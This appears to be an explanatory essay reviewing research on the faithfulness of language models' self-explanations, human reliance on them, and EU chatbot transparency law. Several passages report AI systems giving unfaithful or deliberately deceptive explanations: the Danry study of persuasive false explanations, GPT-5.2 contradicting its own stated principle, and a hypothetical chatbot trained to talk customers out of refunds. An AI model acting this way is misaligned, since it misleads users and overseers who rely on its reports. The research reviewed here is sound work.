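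The researchers tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families in September 2026. After they adjusted for the task, model family and prompt, each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate. The models ranged from 1 billion to over 70 billion weights, or about six doublings, which implies a total rise of about 72 points. The trend cannot continue much further, because the rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

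Larger models are evidently better at finding edits that change their own verdicts, but this may not require any self-knowledge. A competent editor can replace "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a favourable review and change the verdict of almost any reader, human or machine. To detect self-knowledge, researchers would have to show that a model predicts its own verdicts better than an equally skilled outsider does.

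When the researchers asked the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and better matched the words that people had marked as important, so the explanations were more plausible. They were also less faithful, because the edits changed the verdict less often.

### Changing the words but not the facts

If a self-report describes a model's situation, it should stay the same when only the surrounding wording changes. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested this in March 2026 on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

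The models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time with a new demand. They were not told that success was impossible. With every action, they had to describe their current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool described as resetting their processing and clearing "accumulated state", but it only returned a message saying that the reset was complete.

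After a model used this tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated", rated 5, to "cautiously optimistic", rated 3, although the task was as hopeless as before. A similar tool with a neutral description had a much smaller effect, or none. The soothing description lowered the ratings even without the soothing message. Two of the four models still gave lower ratings when told to disregard such language and report only on progress with the task.

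Szeider points out that the reports might not be false, because the description could have changed something inside the network that the ratings then tracked. Either way, nobody could use the ratings to judge how the task was going. The experiment tested only reports of a state, so it doesn't show whether the reasons models give for their decisions are as easy to influence. But it gives developers a good reason to check whether a model's account of itself depends on how they describe its tools.

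### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Developers could also train models to give more faithful explanations, but nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because a remark that sways one model may have no effect on another. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026), Cheah, Siegel and colleagues used each model's own behaviour to decide which explanations to reward.

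In one of the researchers' illustrations, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model must classify the motive as "to be helpful" or "to take credit". It selects "to be helpful". The researchers then add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and suppose that the model now selects "to take credit". A faithful explanation should mention the secrecy if the added word changed the answer, and leave it out if it did not.

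This avoids the main weakness of the hint score, because it also penalises a model for mentioning things that made no difference. The researchers measure the correlation between influence and mention. Let *a* be the number of influential words that the model mentions and *b* the number it omits, and let *c* and *d* be the same for words that had no influence. The correlation is

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

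If a model mentions 75 of 100 influential words and 25 of 100 uninfluential ones, then

φ = (75 × 75 − 25 × 25) / √(100 × 100 × 100 × 100) = 5,000 / 10,000 = 0.5

A model that mentioned every inserted word would get full marks on the hint test, but the researchers give it zero here.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in two ways. The first method trained the model to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed its decision. Llama's score on this question rose from about zero to 0.54, but its explanations of its decisions still left out the words it could now identify. The second method directly rewarded explanations for mentioning a word if and only if that word had changed the answer. With random inserted words, the explanations then reached a correlation of 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen.

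The training carried over well to new sets of questions, but barely to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on random words, scored 0.18 when the insertion was a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and Qwen showed no such transfer. An operator therefore could not assume that a model trained to report the influence of a random word would also report the influence of its system prompt. The scores may also be somewhat too high. The researchers recorded which words were influential before training began, and they acknowledge that the models' decisions may have drifted towards those records.

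*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes training models to answer harder questions, such as what a feature represents, or what would happen if someone changed the network's activity or removed part of the input. A model trained to answer these questions about itself was more accurate than another model trained to answer them about it, even when the other model was more capable. The flip test lacks this comparison with an outside model. However, the more an outside model resembled the one it was explaining, the better it explained that model's features, so part of the advantage may come from this similarity.

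### True reasons and bad advice

A shop could avoid the question of self-knowledge by letting an ordinary program decide on refunds and using the model only to explain the decision. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested this arrangement in November 2026. Because the program made every decision using fixed rules, Arunkumar could calculate all the reasons for each refusal and compare them with the model's explanation.

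In one case, a family applying for public housing in the United States has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone makes it ineligible. Google's Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, generated an explanation that the family's assets were over the limit. The explanation was true and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduces its assets below the limit and reapplies, the program will reject it because of the home.

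Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing the facts it cites, while keeping the request the same, could reverse the decision. The housing refusal has two separate reasons, {assets} and {home}, so changing only the assets would leave the second reason in place. A recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one changeable fact from every reason. Citing a single reason is enough only if it shares such a fact with every other reason.

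The study covers seven rule systems. Three govern US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four govern access to documents and computer systems. Arunkumar drew 420 refusals from these systems, half with one reason and half with several, and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. The table shows how often the explanations were recourse-valid when a refusal had several reasons.

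| Models | Recourse-valid explanations |
|---|---|
| 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion weights | 23 to 70% |
| 4 open models with 27 to 32 billion weights | 44 to 97% |
| 5 leading commercial models | 92 to 99% |

With four or more independent reasons, the average for the commercial models fell to 84 per cent.

Checking whether the stated reason was true did not reliably show whether acting on the explanation would work. Arunkumar measured how well this check separated explanations that would work from those that would not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller models, it scored 0.93 when a refusal had a single reason and 0.49 when it had several. Language models used as judges made the same mistake when asked whether the reasons were correct, giving 84 to 89 per cent of the explanations one of the top two marks. When asked whether acting on the explanation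 would work, the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.97.

Some remedies are simple. Asking for every rule behind the refusal improved 14 of the 15 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points. Letting a model reason before it wrote the explanation also helped a lot. Three of the smaller models averaged 95 per cent when the prompt gave them all the reasons. Asking them what the person should change made almost no difference.

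Even these figures are generous, because an explanation counts as valid if any change to the facts it cites would work, even one it doesn't recommend. Arunkumar also applied the recommendations literally and ran the rules again. When the prompt asked the same three models what the person should change, their advice worked in only 17 to 21 per cent of cases.

The models were explaining someone else's decision, so the study does not measure introspection. Arunkumar came closest to testing a chatbot that has no access to its own workings by withholding the rules. Without them, Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall, and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. A shop that wants its chatbot to explain refusals properly should therefore give it the rules, and preferably the complete list of reasons the program found.

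### Faithful or merely useful?

Some researchers doubt that self-explanations can be faithful. In *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. They consider real introspection unlikely because the model generates the explanation in the same way as the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision it is supposed to explain.

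The existing tests have also drawn criticism. A chatbot may give different answers to the same question, and a missing comma may be enough to change its answer. This is a fair objection to experiments that insert words, because the model may be reacting to the disturbance rather than to the word's meaning. Removing words is no more reliable, since the model may fall back on what it learned in training.

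Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is actionable, meaning that it helps people make better-informed decisions and act on them. A model could translate the results of a more faithful method into plain language. It could also present arguments and leave the decision to a person, for example by giving a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses.

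Faithfulness still matters, because in their view "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". But if the tests cannot establish faithfulness, people cannot know which explanations are safe to act on. The two proposed uses avoid this problem because in one, the facts come from a better source than the model's own account, and in the other, the doctor can judge the arguments on their merits. Emma's customer has neither option if she has only Emma's explanation of why it refused.

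### Explanations that help to predict a model

Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by treating an explanation as evidence about what the model will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might read a description of a patient, decide whether he has heart disease and explain its verdict. Another model then guessed the first model's verdict on a similar patient who differed in one or two details, once without the explanation and once with it.

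The researchers calculate how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers,

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3, which means the explanations have reduced its errors by 30 per cent.

Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11 to 36.5 per cent. By the same formula, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained only about 5 per cent, but the questions were different, and Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors. Explanations that help one language model predict another may help a customer less.

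An explanation might also help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict. The models' own explanations consistently helped more.

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
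| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is real but small, since a model given only the question and the verdict could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Some explanations were worse than none. Between 5 and 15 per cent, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men, contradicting its stated principle. Self-explanations may therefore help on average, but a person who receives one has no assurance that it isn't misleading.

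### Noticing an injected thought

The privileged access hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues call it, is that a model can report things about its own computation that outsiders cannot reliably infer from its behaviour. It is hard to test by conversation, because a model trained on many descriptions of people's thoughts can produce such descriptions whether or not they are true of the model. To test it, researchers need to know what is happening inside the network independently of what the model reports.

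*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), whose results first appeared in 2025, tested whether a Claude model could notice a concept planted in its internal activity. Lindsey recorded the model's activity when a user asked it to talk about a particular word, such as "dust", and subtracted its average activity for other words. The remaining pattern represented "dust". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything.

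When researchers injected the concept of dust into its network, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported detecting an injected thought that seemed to be about dust. With injections at the most effective strength and layer, it detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models reported one. Replies counted only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. The injections did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result.

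In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey describes the ability to notice injections as highly unreliable, and warns that the model may have invented details in its successful reports, such as how the thought felt.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a simpler interpretation. Every trial in Lindsey's experiment was either normal or contained an injection, so a model could succeed by noticing that something was unusual, without recognising that anyone had altered its activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the text of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models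 because it requires a form of access that is not available outside Anthropic.

They also argue that detecting an alteration is not enough for introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total activity in a network exceeded some limit, and it would often be right without examining its own thoughts. In their view, a model introspects only if it represents its own internal states as such, and a test would have to distinguish this from simpler mechanisms. Lindsey sets a similar condition but acknowledges having only indirect evidence that the models meet it.

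At least five groups took up the question within months, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Their results suggest that there is something to detect, but that it is fragile. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports some evidence of introspection in open models that survives controls, although the results depend heavily on the prompt. Singh and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that models can tell that something is odd without being able to identify the injected concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion weights detected injections with 75.2 per cent accuracy without background reading. Its accuracy fell to 37.9 per cent after it read a document about introspection in language models, although similar reading had helped a Qwen model. Barez and colleagues cite a negative result from Song and colleagues,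 who asked models to judge the setting that controls how random their word choices are. The models were no better at judging their own setting than that of other models.

None of these experiments asked a model why it had given a particular reply, but another of Lindsey's comes closer. Lindsey put the unsuitable word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, as if Claude had written it, and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had also added the pattern for bread to the network's activity just before the word, Claude tended to accept it as intentional. Claude's answer therefore depended on its own earlier activity as well as on the text. A model would need this dependence to explain itself faithfully, but here it also led Claude to claim a word that Lindsey had chosen.

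## Should a machine's explanations sound human?

A shop might want its chatbot's explanations to sound like a clerk's so that customers accept them. Researchers who have adapted Turing's test to explanations disagree about whether this is wise. In *A Turing Test for Transparency*, Biessmann and Treu (2021) ask whether judges can tell a machine's explanation from a person's, and see some merit in a machine that passes. In *The Turing Test and the Issue of Trust in AI Systems*, Stacewicz and Sołoducha (2024) argue that a machine built to imitate people cannot be relied on to explain itself honestly.

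### Can people tell who gave the explanation?

Biessmann and Treu recruited 145 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers first read film reviews from a set of 50, decided whether each was positive or negative, and marked the three words that mattered most to their decision. Each worker then saw five reviews they had not read, each with a verdict and three highlighted words, and had to say whether these came from another worker or a program. Biessmann and Treu excluded the 12 workers who had classified fewer than 60 per cent of reviews correctly. The other 133 identified the source correctly in 53 per cent of 670 judgements. The true rate probably lies between about 49 and 57 per cent, so they did little or no better than guessing.

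The program was a simple classifier that ignored word order and highlighted the words in a review most closely associated with its verdict. It was not designed to imitate people. It often highlighted the same words as people did, such as "superb" and "awful", but it also highlighted "family" and "story" in positive reviews and "thing" and "reason" in negative ones. Most people missed the difference between the two kinds of highlights, but when Biessmann and Treu trained a similar classifier to tell them apart, it did better than the workers once it had seen more than about 30 examples.

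Biessmann and Treu accept that this result can count as an achievement, since a machine has given reasons that look like a person's, but they also consider it a hazard. In earlier experiments, people followed a program's wrong predictions when its explanation seemed intuitive, and trusted other people more than programs even when the programs did better. Someone who mistakes a machine's explanation for a person's may therefore trust it too much, though Biessmann and Treu did not measure trust themselves.

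Three highlighted words are also very unlike conversation, because they have no grammar or tone and a reader can't ask a follow-up question. Judges have done better in later, similar tests that used whole passages from language models. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act, such as a robbery at gunpoint, was or was not wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had generated the other. Before they knew that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. When asked afterward to identify the machine's passages, they did significantly better than chance.

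Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4 as a machine because its explanations were too good. If so, it would have had to give worse explanations to pass as human, much as Turing's machine had to make arithmetic mistakes.

In *A moral Turing test* (2026), Garcia, Qian and Palminteri showed 153 judges justifications for choices in moral dilemmas, written by people and by two older OpenAI models. The judges identified the source correctly 64 per cent of the time with one model and 71 per cent with the more advanced one. They were less inclined to agree with a justification when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not it had. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the models' justifications than with people's. Yet they tended to believe that people had written the justifications they agreed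 with.

These results are weak evidence about current chatbots. The models are several years old, and Aharoni and colleagues deliberately did not ask GPT-4 to sound human. The passages also explain why an act is right or wrong, so a machine could write an excellent one without revealing anything about how it reached its verdict.

### Does imitation rule out honesty?

Turing's judges can ask for explanations too, as when the examiner asks about the summer's day in the sonnet. Stacewicz and Sołoducha argue that such requests put the machine in an impossible position.

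1. To pass, a machine must give the explanations that a judge would expect from a human.
2. An honest explanation has to fit the way the machine really works.
3. The machine differs from people in important respects, such as its speed, its precision and how it processes data.
4. An honest explanation would therefore sometimes show that it is a machine.
5. So the machine must sometimes choose between passing the test and explaining itself honestly.

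Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. In an imitation test, "I carried the 1" would sound human, while a more accurate explanation would probably reveal that Claude is a machine.

The step from 3 to 4 does not always hold, because a machine can work differently from a person without its explanation showing the difference. Biessmann and Treu's classifier worked nothing like a human reader, yet people could hardly tell its highlights from human ones. And a question about the subject matter, such as the metre of the sonnet, has the same correct answer for a person and a machine. The conflict therefore arises only for some questions, but this is enough to support Stacewicz and Sołoducha's main conclusion. A machine's success in the test gives people no reason to trust it, because a judge who hears only human-sounding explanations cannot know which of them are honest.

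The argument does not apply to a chatbot that discloses what it is, because the first premise no longer holds. Emma appears under a line that identifies it as an AI assistant, so it is not trying to pass for human. It could therefore tell the customer that its search had found only the returns page without giving anything away.

An AI that discloses it is a machine no longer needs to explain itself as a human would, but it may still do so out of a habit that models pick up from human text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it added numbers by the method taught in school, even though the researchers asking knew it was a machine.

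An explanation can use human wording without giving human reasons. "I only saw the returns page, so I missed the guarantee" is as plain and friendly as a clerk's explanation, and it correctly describes a fault in the software. "I checked with my manager" is false however Emma words it. Stacewicz and Sołoducha don't object to human wording. They want machines to communicate in natural language and to model themselves on people while keeping their "own difference and identity".

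### A test of trustworthiness

Stacewicz and Sołoducha propose four conditions for a test that would give people better grounds for trust.

- The test checks whether the machine can explain its decisions.
- The judge does not reward imitation. A good explanation is consistent and suits the task, even if no person would have given it.
- The judge knows the system's internal rules and compares the explanations with them.
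- The test checks whether the machine can learn. The judge gives it new information or a better solution and sees whether it improves.

One argument starts from "limited trust", in which users expect a system to make mistakes. Such users have more reason to trust a system if someone can find and correct its mistakes. When a system names the algorithm behind a wrong decision, for instance, an engineer knows what to repair.

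A judge could easily compare explanations with known rules for Winograd's SHRDLU, or for an ordinary program that decides on refunds, but nobody has such rules for a language model. Stacewicz and Sołoducha acknowledge in a note that neural networks are hard to explain and that researchers still debate how reliable the methods for explaining them are. They also recognise that learning is a main cause of the problem, so their demand for learning makes their demand for known rules harder to meet. As a solution, they suggest a single mechanism that logs what changes as the system learns and uses the log in its explanations. For a language model, that log would record tiny adjustments to billions of weights and would be no easier to read than the weights themselves.

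A weaker version of the condition can be met, because a judge can know one cause of a reply without knowing all the rules. The experiments with planted hints and injected concepts rely on this, although they can only show that an explanation is false, not that it is complete.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Most users cannot run even the weaker test, so they read the explanation and decide whether to believe the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 308 people and an invented chatbot called Theta. Participants used one reply from Theta to help answer each difficult factual question, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The replies varied in whether they were correct, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations supported the answer but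 did not necessarily describe how a model had reached it.

The table shows how often participants gave the correct answer.

| Theta's reply | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta in both cases. The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. But participants rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong, so they evidently could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong, 65 per cent of participants said they would probably ask one if it gave only its answer, compared with 28 per cent if it added an explanation.

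Sources worked better because they helped people reject wrong answers as well as accept right ones. The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links do not always do. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

Contradictions also helped participants answer correctly when Theta was wrong. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the reply about Brazil, for example, the population figures implied a share closer to half than to two-thirds. Participants gave the correct answer 30.3 per cent of the time when the explanation for a wrong answer was contradictory, and 16.7 per cent when it was consistent. Better writing would have removed the contradictions, which were one of the few clues that Theta was wrong.

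*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who could not check the answers themselves. High-school graduates saw problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

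| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, which made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Written reasoning helped people accept right answers but made almost no difference to wrong ones. The researchers also say that only two-sided arguments led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but the summary did so too, by less. With only about a hundred wrong answers in each group,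 even the seven-point drop in accepting wrong answers with two-sided arguments could be due to chance, so the format deserves a larger trial.

In 83 per cent of cases, participants said the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5 per cent for the written reasoning. Yet a different model had written those arguments afterwards, independently of the reasoning that led to the answer.

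Other recent evidence is mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a model's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance but reduced this difference, and decisions were no more accurate on average. However, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a large benefit on questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for admission to American law schools. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its predictions. The model alone scored 60 per cent. Explanations also made people more likely to recover from the model's mistakes, but they still failed to more than half the time.

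The difference may be what the reader can check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who doesn't know the population of Brazil can only judge whether an explanation sounds right. Emma's customer can't check the explanation either, unless the reply quotes or links to the shop's policy.

People are not good at choosing the explanations that help them check a solution. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (September 2026), Lim, Shin and Hong showed 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats, some with a single planted error. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or divided the problem into smaller ones, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also raised more false alarms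 about correct solutions, and some trusted the solutions highly but were not very willing to check them.

### Explanations in conversation

Mathur and Desai recommend that chatbots explain themselves through dialogue, which assumes that people will understand more if they can ask questions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, expected the same, but their results were less encouraging. They asked 306 people to judge whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw only the model's prediction. Another also had a dashboard of standard tools, which showed, for example, which facts had counted most and what change would reverse the prediction. Three more groups used the same tools through a chat window. In two, the chat followed a script, and in the third, a language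 model chose the tools and put their results into words.

When participants were right at first and the model was wrong, those who saw only the prediction kept their own answer 57 per cent of the time on average, compared with 29 per cent for those who had the dashboard and 11 per cent for those who had the language model. One of the scripted chats did make people who had been wrong more likely to accept correct advice. But the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

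People who talked to the language model also understood less well which facts mattered to the prediction than those who used the dashboard or a scripted chat. Yet they spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes against 22 for those who saw only predictions. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something much better than they do. In this experiment, the chat drew on tools that had analysed the loan model, a protection Emma's customer would not have.

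### Deliberately false explanations

Someone who wanted to mislead people could use this effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works in an experiment with 1,192 Americans. Each participant rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from an AI system, and could then change the rating. Half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason generated by GPT-3, a model from 2020.

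One false headline claimed that the health organisation Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation said this was true and described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh. That detail makes the claim sound researched, though even a real tour would not show that the event was real.

A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a false explanation lowered it by another 0.72. People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's subject were more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation.

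Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing. An honest explanation often confirms what the reader already thinks, which leaves less to change. The researchers had not planned the comparison, and they had selected the explanations for quality. They also mislabeled at least one trivia item, treating "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, when flight recorders are in fact orange. This mistake does not affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

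Explanations increased people's belief in false headlines less when they did not logically support the verdict. Readers can check for this, but doing so is only a partial defence, because a capable model can construct a valid argument from false premises.

### Training explanations to improve decisions

If people prefer explanations that don't help them, developers should not expect to get useful ones by rewarding what people like. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Shu, Guo and colleagues instead rewarded explanations that led people to correct decisions. In a small imitation test, people read a short text and judged whether it was a real Reddit post or a version rewritten by GPT-5.4. The explanations pointed out features to look for without giving a verdict.

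Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read explanations from three leading models. The volunteers were right 51.3 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The researchers used these decisions to train a program that predicts how a person will decide after reading a given text and explanation. They then trained an open model, Qwen 3.6, with the reward

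reward = log *q*

where *q* is the predicted probability that the reader will decide correctly. Smaller terms discouraged long explanations and large departures from the original model. If a better explanation raises *q* from 0.50 to 0.64, the reward rises from about −0.69 to −0.45.

In a new experiment with 1,277 people, estimated accuracy was 50.2 per cent with the text alone, 51.2 per cent with explanations from the untrained model, and 63.8 per cent with the new explanations. A version trained on the explanations people said they preferred did not get above about 55 per cent.

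The ordinary explanations had failed largely because they pointed to signs of a human author even when a machine had written the text. One generated post described someone as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation can draw attention to the informal words, which suggest a person, or to the neat balance of the two feelings, which may suggest a machine. When GPT-5.4 classified the explanations of machine-written texts, fewer than 40 per cent of those from the other methods pointed to machine-like features, compared with 81.4 per cent after the new training.

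The method makes explanations more useful without making them more faithful, because the reward depends only on whether the reader makes the decision the developer labeled as correct. A shop with enough records of its customers' decisions could label "accepts the refusal" as correct and train Emma to talk people out of their refunds.

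## Does the law require an explanation, or only a label?

The European Union's main transparency rule for chatbots requires only that customers know they are talking to a machine, so a shop could comply even if it trained Emma to talk customers out of their refunds. Consumer law might stop the shop for misleading people, but not for failing to explain its software. The laws of the United States, China and South Korea are much the same. Rules for chatbots that seem human mostly require disclosure. People can usually demand an explanation only when a decision has serious consequences for them, regardless of whether the system behind it chats like a person or just produces a score.

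### When a chatbot in the EU must identify itself

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its rule on chatbots, Article 50(1), has applied only since 2 August 2026. The rule requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is a company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. A shop that builds Emma on another company's model and runs it under its own brand probably counts as a provider.

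The duty applies under four conditions, according to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

1. The system is an AI system in the Act's sense.
2. It is meant for a genuine two-way exchange, and does more than collect data or send automatic responses.
3. It communicates with the person directly, without a human in between.
4. The other party is a human being rather than another program.

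Emma meets all four conditions. If a clerk properly checked each of Emma's drafts and sent the replies himself, the third condition would not be met, and the shop would not have to tell the customer that a machine had written them. Having a clerk who could step in is not enough to remove that duty.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) exclude simple rule-based replies from the first condition. ELIZA might therefore need no label, although it fooled some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

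The Act also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of researchers testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. Without the exemption, hiding the machine in such a test would break the rule. The exemption ends when somebody uses the system for anything else.

A provider also need not tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The Commission would limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It covers a coding assistant available only to professional programmers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but not a help-desk chatbot whose replies people may take for a human's.

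Human likeness matters most in this exception, because a natural voice, humanlike writing or a photograph of a person beside the chat window makes it harder for a provider to argue that users are obviously dealing with a machine. The Commission adds that people may know chatbots exist without recognising one when they meet it. The imitation tests support this strict reading. Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, a warning ordinary customers don't get, and still often chose the wrong one.

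### What counts as telling people

The provider must clearly disclose the AI by the start of the first interaction. The guidelines suggest a sentence such as "You are interacting with an AI system" near the box where people type. The line above Emma's chat window is nearly identical and should be enough.

A shop cannot rely solely on its terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, or a general notice that "Services on this website use AI". The word "assistant" is also not enough by itself, because it could describe a person.

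The Commission also rejects "this system uses LLMs" (large language models). A customer who doesn't know the abbreviation learns nothing from it, and one who does might still wonder whether the system wrote the reply or only helped a clerk write it. The sentence explains a little about how the system works in general, but Article 50(1) requires disclosure of whether the speaker is a machine.

One notice at the start is usually enough, but providers must also ensure that the system discloses what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it. Outside research, the prompt in the Finnish experiment would have broken this rule, because it told ChatGPT to say it was human if anyone asked. The duty covers only what the system is. Emma must tell the truth if the customer types "Are you a person?", but Article 50 doesn't require an answer to "Why did you refuse?"

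The guidelines call for periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as those involving children, people in emotional distress, AI companions, or advice on money, law or health. They also mention complaints handling, so a cautious shop might have Emma repeat the notice during a long dispute.

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum is

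0.03 × €10,000,000,000 = €300,000,000

For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of 20 million euros could therefore pay at most 600,000 euros. National authorities handle most of the enforcement, and anyone affected can complain to them.

### Who can ask for reasons

Article 86 of the same Act creates a right to explanation, but Emma's customer cannot use it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the right applies only when someone has made a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III covers uses such as hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum. It also lists systems that protect critical infrastructure, but the right does not cover those. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant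 way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone who meets these conditions can demand an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that used the system to make the decision. This article doesn't require one from the company that built the model. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

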